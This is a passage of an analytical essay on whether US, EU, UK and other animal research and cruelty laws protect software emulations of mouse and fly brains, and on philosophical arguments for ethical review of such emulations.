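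The *Guide* has no ninth edition yet. The National Academies' page for the *Update of the Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* describes the committee that will write it as "in formation", and the Academies plan to publish the revisions online in phases. AAALAC International's *FAQs*, updated in August 2026, still refer to the eighth edition. AAALAC is a private organisation that accredits more than 1,200 animal programmes in 52 countries, most of which must also follow local law. A ninth edition could discuss emulations, and committees would take notice because PHS-funded institutions must use the *Guide*. But it could not by itself change the definition in the PHS Policy or the Animal Welfare Act.

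### What an IACUC must review

Both sets of rules require a committee, but they don't apply to all the same institutions. The Animal Welfare Act defines a research facility as a school above secondary level, an organisation or a person that uses or intends to use live animals in research, and that either buys or transports live animals in commerce or receives federal research money. The Department of Agriculture may exempt facilities that don't use dogs or cats, unless they do mainly biomedical work on substantial numbers of animals. The PHS Policy requires a covered institution that does research on live vertebrates to have an IACUC and to have an Animal Welfare Assurance, a written commitment to follow the policy, on file with OLAW (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

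The Animal Welfare Act requires a committee of at least three members. The PHS requires at least five, including a practising scientist and someone whose main concerns are not scientific. A university usually runs one committee that meets both requirements. The committee inspects the animal facilities and reviews the whole programme every six months, looks into complaints, and reviews research before it starts and again before any significant change.

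The same definitions limit what the committee must review. The regulation under the Animal Welfare Act defines an "activity" as the parts of a research, testing or teaching procedure "that involve the care and use of animals". If a team records from living hamsters to improve an emulated one, the committee must approve the recordings, but the thousands of emulation runs that follow in the same project are not an activity.

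The table shows whether each kind of project must go to an IACUC under federal rules.

| Project | Animal Welfare Act | PHS Policy |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist or company runs a model built from published data | No | No |
| A university uses a PHS grant only to run such a model | No | No |
| A company buys hamsters with private money and records from their brains | Yes, unless the department has exempted it | No |
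| A company uses private money to record from laboratory-bred mice | No | No |
| A university uses a PHS grant to record from laboratory-bred mice | No | Yes |
| A university uses a PHS grant to record from larval zebrafish | No | Yes |
| A university uses a PHS grant to record from octopuses | No | No, but NIH encourages review |
| A university uses a PHS grant to record from flies | No | No |

Nothing in the Animal Welfare Act, the 1985 Act or the PHS Policy forbids an IACUC to review more than this, and many do. Florida State University's *Applicability of the Animal Welfare Act and PHS Policy to Dead Animals*, for example, describes a committee that reviews research on tissue from animals that were already dead. The Animal Welfare Act restricts the Secretary of Agriculture's interference with the design of experiments, but this restriction doesn't apply to universities.

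The precedents for wider review all involve real animals or their tissue, so a committee that reviewed emulations would go further than any of them. Its authority would come only from its institution, which could refuse permission for a run or discipline a researcher who ignored the committee, but neither OLAW nor the Department of Agriculture would have grounds to act.

### State cruelty laws

Every state makes cruelty to animals a crime. These laws could matter more than the federal ones in one respect, because they apply to anyone, including a hobbyist who runs an emulated fly brain on a home computer. Some states also define "animal" very broadly.

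New York's cruelty law defines "animal" to include "every living creature except a human being". Read literally, this covers flies, which no federal animal research rule protects, although the offence still requires conduct such as unjustifiably injuring or torturing the animal. An emulation would have difficulty qualifying as "living". A few artificial life researchers have argued that programs which copy themselves and evolve are literally alive, but an emulated mouse does neither. It also doesn't eat, grow or reproduce outside a virtual world, so a judge applying the ordinary meaning of "living" would have little trouble concluding that it is not alive. An advocate could argue that the definition only "includes" living creatures and so might cover other things too. But the emulation would then have to be an "animal" in the ordinary sense of the word, and the argument under the federal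 Act failed on that point.

California's cruelty law defines "animal" to include "every dumb creature", where "dumb" means unable to speak, and the definition doesn't contain the word "living". This gives an advocate a slightly stronger argument for protecting an emulated mouse, which can't speak. One of Merriam-Webster's definitions of "creature" is "something created either animate or inanimate", but no court would accept that sense, which also covers chairs, in a law about beating animals and depriving them of food and water. California also describes cruelty in terms of "physical pain or suffering", so a prosecutor would have to prove that the program suffered, which nobody currently knows how to do.

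The wording most favorable to emulated animals may be in *Commonwealth v. Turner* (1887), a Massachusetts case about a captive fox released for dogs to chase. The state's highest court explained that "animal" in its common meaning includes "all irrational beings", a phrase that might reasonably describe an emulated dog that could suffer. However, the court was deciding whether the law protected wild animals as well as domestic ones, and it had no reason to consider anything that was not alive. Many other states' definitions rule out even this argument. Oregon, for instance, defines an animal as a nonhuman mammal, bird, reptile, amphibian or fish.

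Even where the definition is broad, there are two further obstacles to protecting an emulation. First, New York exempts properly conducted experiments at approved laboratories, and California exempts those carried out under the authority of a medical college or university, so an emulation covered by these laws could still lose their protection in an approved laboratory. Second, because a conviction can mean prison, the Constitution requires a criminal law to give fair warning of what it prohibits. Someone who ran a simulated mouse today would have had no warning that a nineteenth-century phrase about creatures applied to software, so a court would very probably dismiss a charge against them.

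## How European and UK law define a protected animal

A laboratory mouse has more protection in Europe than in the United States. The EU and the UK require approval for experiments on mice whoever funds them, so a company that could record from mice in San Francisco without federal review would need authorisation in Paris or London. A simulated mouse has no protection in any of these places. Like US law, the European and UK laws protect listed groups of animals, and in research they cover those animals only while they are alive. Even if there is evidence that something else can suffer, these laws don't protect it until legislators or ministers add it to the list.

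### Article 1 of the Directive

Article 1(3) of the European Union's Directive covers "live non-human vertebrate animals" and "live cephalopods". The vertebrates include larvae that feed independently and mammal foetuses in the last third of their development, which for a mouse is roughly the last week before birth. Article 1(4) adds vertebrates at earlier stages of development if researchers will let them live beyond those stages and the work is likely to make them suffer once they have reached the protected stage.

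The Directive doesn't say at what age a larva counts as feeding independently. According to *EU Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes*, a guide from Norecopa, Norway's national platform for the three Rs, a common cutoff for zebrafish is five days after fertilisation. This matters for emulation because teams that record from whole zebrafish brains often use larvae of about that age, so a day's difference can decide whether they need authorisation. The PHS Policy applies earlier, from hatching, which for zebrafish is two or three days after fertilisation.

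Under Article 1(2), the Directive applies until someone has killed the animal, rehomed it or returned it to a suitable habitat. If the MICrONS team had worked in the EU, its mouse would have lost protection when staff killed it, before anyone sliced the brain. This would be true even if the procedure were still under way. Article 17 treats a procedure as lasting until no further observations are to be made for it, and an emulation could supply observations for years. The Directive also leaves no room to argue that an uploaded mouse lives on in software, since staff killed the original. The words "live or dead" in the Animal Welfare Act left a little room for that argument.

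The word "live" therefore excludes a simulated mouse. EU law is equally authentic in every official language, and the German and French texts use *lebende* and *vivants*, which mean "living", so the English use of "live" for running software does not bring a simulation within the definition. Even without that word, an advocate would have to show that a program is a vertebrate animal.

A European laboratory can record from fruit flies and kill them without authorisation under the Directive because flies, though alive, are neither vertebrates nor cephalopods. An emulated fly also falls outside the Directive, both because it is not a vertebrate or cephalopod and because it is not alive.

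The European Commission's *Working document on specific articles in Directive 2010/63/EU* (2011), which it agreed with national authorities, gives them a key question for deciding whether a study is covered: does it have a scientific or educational purpose and involve live vertebrates or live cephalopods? They consider the exemptions only if the answer is yes. The answer is no for a project that only runs a simulation.

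The most recent amendments, which apply from 4 December 2026, don't change any of this. Norecopa lists new standards of care for zebrafish, cephalopods and some birds, and changes to the permitted methods of killing. One of these changes directly affects mouse projects, because laboratories may no longer kill rodents with argon or nitrogen.

### The needle threshold

Under Article 3(1) of the Directive, even a study on living mice needs authorisation only if it may cause them at least as much harm as a needle would. Because of the word "may", a researcher can't avoid authorisation by predicting that the animal will probably be fine. Under Article 1(2), an experiment still falls under the Directive if the animal is given pain relief or even full anaesthesia.

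The European Commission's examples of work below the threshold include withholding food from an adult rat for less than 24 hours, and open field testing, in which researchers put an animal in an empty arena and watch where it goes. Several mild steps can together exceed the threshold, as when researchers repeatedly withhold food.

The pain threshold in Article 3(1) only excludes mild experiments, so it can't extend the Directive to emulations. The article concerns the use "of an animal" and the pain it may cause "the animal", so an emulation would first have to qualify as an animal under Article 1. This would be true even if an emulated mouse could feel a simulated injury, which might well be worse than a needle.

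### The argument from recital 8

EU laws open with numbered recitals, which set out the legislators' reasons for acting. According to recital 8 of the Directive, cephalopods should be included because scientists have found evidence that they can suffer. Recital 9 gives a similar reason for covering mammal foetuses, and recital 6 calls for higher standards as knowledge of animals' capacity to suffer grows.

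An advocate could build a good argument on these recitals. They show that the legislators wanted to protect whatever science finds able to suffer, and had already extended protection beyond vertebrates for that reason. If researchers produced evidence of that quality for an emulated mouse, excluding the mouse would be arbitrary. European judges also tend to give a law's purpose more weight than American judges do.

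The argument fails because a recital can't override the articles that follow it. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), a German company had exported cheese to Yugoslavia with an EU subsidy, and the customs office wanted the money back because the cheese was intended for processing. According to a recital, the subsidy was calculated for cheese meant for direct consumption, so the German court asked the European Court of Justice whether cheese for processing was excluded. The Court answered that a recital "has no binding legal force" and can't justify departing from a law's provisions or reading them in a way clearly contrary to their wording.

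They relied on *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), a Swedish prosecution over the insemination of cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a heavily muscled breed prone to difficult births. The Swedish court asked whether the preamble to a cattle-breeding directive allowed national exceptions that the articles did not, and the answer was no. Someone who used recital 8 to add software to "live non-human vertebrate animals" would also be relying on a preamble for something the articles do not provide.

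The explanatory notes to the UK's *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* describe starting with a law's wording and using its recitals to establish its purpose if the wording is ambiguous. "Live vertebrate animal" has some borderline cases, possibly including the pig brains in the BrainEx study, but a program clearly falls outside the term.

Recital 8 also counts against the advocate. The legislators had evidence that cephalopods suffer and still had to name them in Article 1 to protect them. If evidence alone were enough to protect an animal, they could have left cephalopods out of the article.

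National authorities can't solve the problem by interpreting EU law broadly themselves. As the Commission's working document notes, only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

### What member states can do alone

Article 2 lets a member state keep stricter rules than the Directive's only if they were in force on 9 November 2010, and it required the state to report them to the Commission before 2013. A member state can therefore no longer introduce stricter rules of this kind for laboratory mice. The restriction applies only to "animals falling within the scope of this Directive", which excludes flies, crabs and emulations, so a member state has more freedom to regulate experiments on emulated mice than to tighten the rules for real ones.

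Such a state would still have to respect the EU's rules on free trade. *Nilsson* restates that national trading rules count as restrictions if they could hinder trade between member states, even indirectly, and that a state must justify them. The Commission argued there that, because the EU had not harmonised the protection of animals in breeding, a state could still rely on the Treaty's exception for animal health. That exception would be hard to use for an emulation, which has no health in the ordinary sense, so public morality seems a likelier ground.

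A national requirement that universities obtain ethical review before running a high-fidelity emulation would hardly affect trade and should be easy to defend, but a ban on emulation software from another member state would be much harder to defend. The EU's AI Act might also limit national rules on commercial emulations if the emulations count as AI systems, though it exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research.

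### Ethics review of EU-funded research

EU research grants have their own ethics review, which covers more than the Directive does. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme for 2021–2027, fill in a table of ethics issues. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) explains each heading, and officials were still using the guide in March 2026.

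Under the heading on animals, a team first states whether its project involves animals at all, and then whether they are vertebrates. A team that plans to record from living flies should therefore answer yes to the first question, although the Directive doesn't cover flies, while a team that only runs an emulated mouse would answer no. The guide lists computer models among the possible replacements for live animals.

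The emulation might fit better under artificial intelligence. Whether a spiking model of a brain counts as AI is debatable, but the trained controllers that make Eon Systems' virtual fly walk probably count. Most of the questions under that heading concern people, such as whether the system could discriminate against them or influence their decisions, but the guide ends with a question about any other ethical issues the AI raises, and its examples include lifelike humanoid robots. The version of the form in the Slovak Academy of Sciences' *Ethics Issues table* (2026) has a shorter AI heading, with a question about "human rights and values".

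The most natural place is the last heading, "Other ethics issues", where applicants have 1,000 characters to describe anything not covered in the table. They may have a duty to use it, because Article 19 of the Horizon Europe regulation requires a self-assessment of "all the foreseeable ethics issues" in a project's objective, implementation and likely impact (quoted in Fernandez-Ranada, 2026, *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*). An applicant could reasonably leave the box blank for a partial model of a fly, but suffering is at least a foreseeable issue for a detailed mouse emulation that researchers plan to put through simulated injuries.

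Ethics experts then screen the proposals in line for funding. They can clear a project, or require later checks or an independent ethics adviser. Serious or complex cases go to at least four outside experts, who can impose conditions. In exceptional cases, after a second assessment, they can declare a project ethically unacceptable. An emulation could therefore face a demanding review in the EU without any change in the law.

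This process relies on someone raising the issue. The form never mentions emulations, and the guide gives experts no standard for judging one, so two panels could easily treat the same project differently. Privately funded companies don't go through the process at all.

### ASPA's definition of "living"

Section 1 of the UK's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* protects "any living vertebrate other than man" and "any living cephalopod". Its definition is close to the Directive's, with small differences for young animals. Birds and reptiles, like mammals, are protected once two-thirds of their gestation or incubation has passed, so a chick is protected for about a week before it hatches. Fish and amphibians are protected once they can feed independently.

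Unlike the Directive, ASPA defines when an animal stops living. Under section 1(4), an animal continues to live until "the permanent cessation of circulation or the destruction of its brain". Making a mouse connectome involves both, because pumping fixative through the heart permanently ends circulation and slicing destroys the brain. The end of circulation is enough by itself, even if someone argues that the brain is not destroyed when its structure survives in the data. Section 1(4) only determines when a living animal has died, so it does not extend protection to a program that was never alive.

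The definition could matter more for a project like BrainEx, in which pumps restored circulation in the largely intact brains of pigs that had been dead for four hours. A UK regulator could fairly ask whether circulation had ceased permanently. The pigs' own circulation probably had, because a machine was moving artificial fluid through each isolated brain. Still, a British team would be wise to ask the Home Office before starting.

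Section 2 of ASPA uses the same needle threshold as the Directive. However, when deciding whether a procedure may cause pain, the Home Office must disregard anaesthetics and anything else that makes the animal unable to feel, including decerebration, which removes or disconnects the upper part of the brain. This is sensible, because researchers could otherwise avoid needing a licence by promising good pain relief. But it means ASPA protects a decerebrate mouse, which probably feels nothing, while it would not protect an emulated mouse even if that mouse could suffer.

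Ministers can extend ASPA to other invertebrates by order, but section 1(5) defines an invertebrate as an "animal", so they could not use an order to add software. No change is under way either. In the 3 June debate recorded in Hansard's *Draft Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), a House of Commons committee agreed to what the minister called "technical amendments" after Brexit. All three parties that spoke agreed that the regulations left existing standards or policy unchanged.

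### The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022

The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 defines an animal as any vertebrate other than *Homo sapiens*, any cephalopod mollusc and any decapod crustacean, such as a crab, lobster or shrimp. The definition doesn't use the word "living", so an emulated mouse avoids the first obstacle in ASPA. But the mouse would still have to be a vertebrate, which the Act defines as an "animal" of the sub-phylum Vertebrata, a biological group that doesn't include programs.

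Despite its name, the Act contains no test of sentience. Its official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*, explain that every animal on the list counts as sentient, so nobody has to prove that a particular shrimp can suffer. A program would not count as an animal under the Act even if someone proved that it could suffer.

Even if the Act covered emulated animals, it would give them little practical protection, because it doesn't license or forbid experiments. It set up the Animal Sentience Committee, which reports on whether the government has had "all due regard" to the effects of its policies on animal welfare. Ministers must respond to Parliament within three months, but they don't have to follow the committee's advice.

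The Animal Sentience Committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*, dated January 2026, compares ten UK laws and finds the differences between their definitions of an animal scientifically unjustifiable. The broadest definition is in the Zoo Licensing Act 1981, which covers insects and any other multicellular organism that is not a plant or a fungus. A fruit fly is an animal under that Act, but a program emulating one is not, because a program is not an organism. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main cruelty law in England and Wales, covers only vertebrates, so it does not protect flies, whereas New York's cruelty law does if read literally.

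The committee wants ASPA to protect decapods and recommends a clear process for reviewing new evidence of sentience. It notes growing discussion of insects and arachnids but does not mention software. Even for decapods, progress is slow. Four years after Parliament recognised crabs as sentient, a British laboratory could still experiment on them without a licence. *Regulation of decapods* (Reynolds, 2026), a letter of March 2026, sets out the Home Office's plan to begin with industry-led welfare standards and voluntary reporting, and to consider adding decapods to ASPA later.

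### Switzerland, Norway and New Zealand

Some countries protect more kinds of animals than the EU or the UK, but the three examined here apply their rules on experiments only to living animals.

Switzerland's Animal Welfare Act covers vertebrates and lets the federal government add invertebrates based on scientific evidence about their sentience. The government has added cephalopods and crustaceans such as crabs and lobsters. The Act also protects an animal's dignity, which people can violate without causing pain, for instance by humiliating the animal or treating it excessively as a mere instrument. The Act refers to the dignity of animals and defines an animal experiment as a measure that uses live animals, but the concept of dignity might still appeal to someone who wants to protect emulations, because it doesn't require proof that they feel anything.

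Norway is not an EU member but applies the Directive through the European Economic Area. Its experiment rules also protect decapods from the time they begin to feed as larvae. Its general Animal Welfare Act of 2009 covers mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish, decapods, squid, octopuses and honey bees. Honey bees have about a million neurons, and their inclusion shows that the Act does not rule out insects as a class, though it does not cover fruit flies. The list does not require each animal to be "live", but every entry is a biological group, so a Norwegian court would have as little reason as a British one to place a program in any of them.

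New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act 1999 has the wording least favourable to emulations. It protects "any live member of the animal kingdom" that belongs to a listed group, including octopuses, squid, crabs, lobsters and crayfish. The government can add other groups, but only from the animal kingdom. It could therefore protect living fruit flies by order, but protecting emulated ones would require a new Act.

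### Four cases compared

The table shows whether each law covers an experiment on a living or simulated animal. The mouse is one bred for research, and the PHS column applies to work funded by the Public Health Service. Simulating the mouse removes its protection under three of the four sets of rules. The fourth, the Animal Welfare Act, doesn't cover mice bred for research even when they are alive. It does cover hamsters, so simulating a hamster would remove protection under all four. Simulating the fly doesn't change its status under any of them.

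| Case | Animal Welfare Act | PHS Policy | The Directive | ASPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living mouse | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated mouse | No | No | No | No |
| Living fly | No | No | No | No |
| Simulated fly | No | No | No | No |

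## Simulation as a replacement for animals, and the case for protecting emulations

Animal welfare laws in the EU, the UK and the United States encourage researchers to use simulated mice but do not protect them. Scientists who want to experiment on living mice generally have to consider alternatives, including computer models.

### The duty to use other methods

Article 4(1) of the European Union's Directive requires member states to ensure that "wherever possible" researchers use a scientifically satisfactory method without live animals. Article 13(1) forbids a procedure altogether if EU legislation recognises another way of getting the result without a live animal. In practice this ban mostly affects standard safety tests, for which EU law lists accepted methods. No EU law recognises an emulated mouse as a way of studying anything, so the existence of an emulation would not allow an authority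 to refuse an experiment on living mice under Article 13(1). The authority could still ask under Article 4(1) why the researchers could not use the emulation instead. Section 2A of ASPA contains a similar duty.

The US rules are weaker. NIH's 1985 *U.S. Government Principles for the Utilization and Care of Vertebrate Animals*, which underlie the PHS Policy, list "mathematical models, computer simulation, and in vitro biological systems" as methods researchers should consider. The Animal Welfare Act's regulations also require a researcher planning a painful procedure to explain in writing how they looked for alternatives. A US committee can therefore ask about an emulation, but the researcher may answer that it isn't good enough.

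Under the Directive, a method counts as a replacement if it uses no live animals. The word "live" excludes an emulated mouse from the Directive's protection and also makes the emulation an acceptable substitute, without requiring anyone to consider whether it could suffer.

Reviewers are used to that question in other cases. Under Article 13(2), they must prefer procedures on animals with the lowest capacity to experience pain. The UK's national centre for the three Rs, the NC3Rs, counts experiments on living fruit flies as "partial replacement", on the grounds that scientists do not currently consider flies capable of suffering. If evidence emerged that an emulated mouse could suffer, a reviewer might reasonably treat the emulation as a partial replacement too.

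### Policies of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 governments have promoted non-animal methods much more actively. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, published a roadmap for making animal safety studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. On 21 September 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests", so that companies don't read the regulations as requiring animals. The agency lists computer models among the newer methods. The rule doesn't ban animal studies or require fewer of them.

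NIH said in 2025 that it would stop issuing funding calls reserved for animal models. In September 2026 it announced five further initiatives, including $88 million for ten construction projects and a plan to recruit grant reviewers who specialise in human-based methods (NIH, 2026). Its institutes for cancer and for heart, lung and blood disease now tell applicants to justify in the public abstract any use of animals, according to the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine's *Physicians Committee Applauds New Guidance on Animal Use From Two NIH Institutes*.

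NIH's stated goal is to reduce animal use "whenever feasible", without a specific figure. The campaign group Rise for Animals objects in *NIH Is Investing in NAMs, But Will Animals Be Spared?* (2026) that NIH would also have trouble showing a reduction. NIH is still asking institutions whether they could report each year how many vertebrates they use.

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission published a roadmap for phasing out animal testing in chemical safety assessments, after two years of work with EU agencies. The Commission and the agencies are now turning to implementation, and EFSA's *Workshop on implementing EC Roadmap on phasing out animal testing* covers pesticides and biocides.

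The UK government's strategy, launched in November 2025, has the widest scope. PETA UK's *The Government Must End Experiments on Animals* describes it as the first to commit to phasing out all forms of animal testing, including in basic research. Its dated targets are more modest and include ending regulatory skin and eye irritation tests on animals by the end of 2026, ending tests of botulinum toxin on mice by 2027, and reducing certain drug studies on dogs and primates by 2030. NC3Rs (2026) has published an update on the strategy's commitments. The centre's *Supporting the use of replacement approaches in regulatory safety assessment* (2026) describes a database it has set up to help companies find replacement methods.

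These policies may support emulated mice less than they seem to. Most of the US money and attention goes to methods based on human biology, such as miniature organs grown from human cells, because results in mice often don't predict how people will react to a drug. An emulated mouse would have the same weakness. It would be most useful in neuroscience, where researchers often want to know how the mouse brain works. The UK strategy applies to that research more clearly than the other policies do. None of the announcements addresses whether a replacement might have welfare of its own.

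### An accurate model of pain

For most non-animal methods, there is no reason to consider protecting the replacement itself. A set of equations for how the liver breaks down a drug can replace some mice without reproducing anything a mouse feels. The difficulty arises with models of the brain, most obviously in pain research.

A company testing a new painkiller might use a standard test that measures how quickly a mouse flicks its tail away from heat. The flick is largely a spinal reflex, so a model of the spinal cord might predict it, and few people would worry about a simulated reflex. But a drug can slow a reflex without relieving pain, for instance by making the animal drowsy. Researchers therefore also use tests in which a mouse in pain learns to prefer the chamber where it was given relief. To replace the mouse in that test, an emulation would have to reproduce whatever makes the pain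 bad enough for a mouse to learn from relief. An emulation that did this well would be valuable to the company, but the possibility that it was in pain would be hard to dismiss.

*How much should we care for virtual mice?* (Sandberg, 2015) describes a perfect software copy of an animal as "the ideal lab animal" and asks whether an experiment too painful for a real animal might also be too painful for the copy. Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) argues similarly that experimenting on a living animal teaches us little about ourselves if the animal is not like us, and that if it is like us, we should not do to it what we would not do to a person. An emulation differs in that it might resemble a mouse in its behaviour and neural activity, which is all that testing requires, and still feel nothing.

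### Sandberg's principle

Anders Sandberg, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who had worked as a computational neuroscientist, gave the best-known answer in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). He proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones, which means assuming that an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly.

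The case for protecting emulations starts from the definition of an emulation. *Can software suffer?*, a publisher's summary of the paper (2014), quotes Sandberg's requirement that its internal causal structure be "essentially the same as the original brain". If a living mouse's suffering depends on that structure, a true emulation of the mouse can suffer too. Sandberg doesn't expect agreement or easy proof on whether software can suffer. But caring for a program that feels nothing wastes some time and computing, while neglecting one that does feel could cause a great deal of suffering. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg therefore recommends a "better safe than sorry" strategy.

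US policy already takes this approach to living animals. Under Principle IV of the Government Principles, reprinted in the National Academies' *Education and Training in the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (1991), researchers should consider that what causes pain in people may cause pain in other animals, "unless the contrary is established". The analogy is weaker for emulations, though. People and mice share ancestors, nervous tissue and responses to many painkillers, whereas an emulation shares only what its makers have copied. If they also adjusted it until it behaved like a mouse, that behaviour is weak evidence that it feels anything.

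Sandberg also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the emulation feeling anything. He argues that if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, "the same cruel impulse is present" in pinching a simulated one. This may be a fair criticism of someone who torments a virtual animal for fun, but it doesn't apply well to laboratories, because a scientist testing a painkiller isn't acting on a cruel impulse, whether the animal is real or simulated.

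The argument from causal structure is the better one, but it applies fully only to faithful copies. Sandberg seems to accept this. After switching off an office computer, Sandberg wondered whether deleting the neural network on it was a kind of killing, and decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of bacteria. Someone has to judge how faithful a model is before applying the principle, which could be very difficult for a partial model of a mouse.

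### Mandelbaum's doubts and the biological theory

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) gives two reasons to doubt that emulating a brain would reproduce a mind. The paper is about human uploads, but both reasons apply to mice.

One objection to emulation is that a connectome leaves out too much. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, change how neurons behave. They can switch a whole circuit on or off, or change a neuron from steady firing to bursts. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can put an animal to sleep or excite it, probably without altering its wiring. Mandelbaum concludes that if mental states depend on details below the level of the neuron, emulation will need far more information than its supporters expect.

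Mandelbaum's objection to treating a wiring-only model as sentient is a good one, but it doesn't resolve the conflict over pain research, because the same omissions make the model useless for that research. Morphine works by binding to opioid receptors, which a wiring diagram doesn't include. To test morphine-like drugs on an emulated mouse, a company would have to add the receptors and their effects, and the more of this chemistry it added, the weaker the objection would become.

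Mandelbaum's other reason concerns consciousness. The higher-order thought theory holds that a mental state is conscious when the creature has a thought about it. The global workspace theory holds that a state is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and movement. Both theories define consciousness by what a state does, so software could in principle be conscious. The biological theory, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, holds that the specific machinery of neurons is essential, including the way they convert signals between electrical and chemical form. If that is right, an ordinary computer running an emulated mouse would feel nothing, however accurate the emulation.

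Some of Block's evidence comes from an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. They can report most of any row if cued to it afterwards, but without a cue they can report only three or four letters in total. Block infers that they consciously see all twelve, though most never become available for report, and that being conscious therefore can't just mean being available for report. Other researchers dispute this. Even if Block is right, the experiment counts against particular accounts of what consciousness does, but it does not show that only living cells can be conscious.

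If the biological theory is true, it removes the conflict, because an emulated mouse could do everything a pain researcher needs without feeling pain. Mandelbaum says we can't currently claim that the theory is true, only that it is "very much alive". Mandelbaum also suggests that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no motivation to do anything. This suggestion favours protection. If it is right, an emulated mouse that worked for relief as a living mouse does would be some evidence of feeling, and a defender of the biological theory would have to explain its apparent motivation in another way.

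### Birch and Sebo on uncertain cases

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo offer ways to act before anyone knows which theory of consciousness is correct. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reviews both approaches. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch calls something a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. His candidates include all adult vertebrates, all adult insects, and AI systems with the computational features that theories such as the global workspace theory associate with consciousness.

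A living fly is therefore a candidate, but it doesn't follow that a model of a fly is one too. Birch's case for insects rests partly on a brain region called the central complex, and Eon's model contains a copy of its wiring. But Birch gives most weight to evidence that an animal trades off risks against opportunities. Hermit crabs, for example, tolerate stronger electric shocks before leaving a better shell. Eon's fly has no real hunger and cannot form long-term memories, and nobody has shown it making this kind of trade-off.

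Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that a chess program also weighs the loss of a bishop against a better position, presumably without feeling anything. That seems right, so behaviour alone shouldn't qualify an emulation for protection. It would be better evidence if the emulation made the same trade-off as the animal through the same neurons and patterns of activity.

An accurate mouse emulation would probably qualify as a sentience candidate. It would meet the second half of Birch's definition more easily than most software, because scientists know a good deal about which cells in a mouse respond to injury, so reviewers would know where to look for signs of possible suffering. Birch's principle demands less than Sandberg's. Under it, creating a risk of suffering for a sentience candidate is negligent unless someone has considered what precautions would be proportionate, and Birch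 would have panels of citizens judge proportionality. Somebody would therefore have to consider precautions before an experiment on an emulated mouse, though the emulation wouldn't necessarily receive the same treatment as a living mouse.

Sebo and Robert Long set a lower bar in a 2023 paper, which argued that a being deserves some moral consideration if it has at least a one in a thousand chance of sentience. On that view, Mandelbaum's doubts would have to be very strong to exclude an accurate emulation of a mouse. Someone who was 90% sure of the biological theory would still leave a 10% chance that it is false.

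Small chances matter more when runs are cheap. Suppose a study would use $M$ living mice, that the emulated version takes $k$ runs for each mouse it replaces, and that $p$ is the chance that the emulation feels pain as a mouse does. Replacing the mice then lowers the expected amount of suffering only if

$$p \, k \, M < M, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < \frac{1}{k}$$

If one run of the emulation replaces each mouse, switching reduces expected suffering unless the emulation is certain to suffer, but at 1,000 runs per mouse the chance that it suffers must be below 0.1%. This assumes that each run would be as painful as the experiment on the living animal and that suffering adds up across runs, which is debatable if the runs are identical. Even if the emulation probably feels nothing, a reviewer should still consider how many painful runs a team plans.

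### The cost to living animals

The main practical objection to review is that it could harm living mice. Laboratories use millions of them a year, and the evidence that mice suffer is far stronger than the evidence that any program does. If forms and committee meetings made emulations slower or more expensive to use, some researchers might stay with animals. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, in their criticism of Birch, point out that an appeal to caution doesn't settle which mistake to be most cautious about. In this case, caution about emulations could lead to more harm to mice.

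A sensible reply is to keep review light and apply it only above some threshold of fidelity and risk. Liver models, organs on chips and today's fly projects would be exempt, so the great majority of replacement methods would be unaffected. This only partly answers the objection, because an emulation good enough to replace mice in pain research would cross the threshold. But in Europe, and in US laboratories with PHS funding, researchers also need approval to use living mice, so the emulation remains more convenient as long as its review is quicker and easier.

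A US company spending its own money can record from laboratory-bred mice without federal review, so a rule requiring review of all accurate emulated mice would make the emulation harder to use than the animal. That would be bad for mice. One way to avoid it is to never review an emulation more strictly than the same experiment on the living animal.

Another objection is that review might not work. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, agrees that emulations would be extremely vulnerable, since anyone with access to the computer could alter or erase them. But Chomanski doubts that extending the Animal Welfare Act would help, because it excludes laboratory mice and rats and, according to some scholars, is weakly enforced. There is also little solid evidence that ethics boards protect human research subjects. John Basl, whom Chomanski quotes, worries, however, that researchers without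 oversight or training are less likely to think about their subjects' welfare.

Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused emulations and keep part of the damages, while admitting that this would give them a financial interest in abuse. Such a lawsuit would also face the same problem of proof as a cruelty prosecution, whereas a committee can require precautions based on a risk. Chomanski's evidence is a reason to keep review modest and check whether it works, but not a strong reason to have no review.

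### Today's fly and a future mouse

The arguments don't support requiring review for today's fly models. These models have identical simplified neurons, almost no chemistry and little or no learning, so they are far from the faithful copies that Sandberg's principle is about. Even if the principle applied to them, it would only require researchers to treat them as well as living flies, which they can already experiment on without such review.

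*A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) makes a gentler case. Webb thinks the fly connectome is unlikely to be sentient and doesn't want the video game experiments to stop, but is uneasy that people show so little respect for something derived from a living animal, and asks what will happen when the connectome comes from a cat. That prospect is a reason for researchers to start discussing the issue now, while little is at stake.

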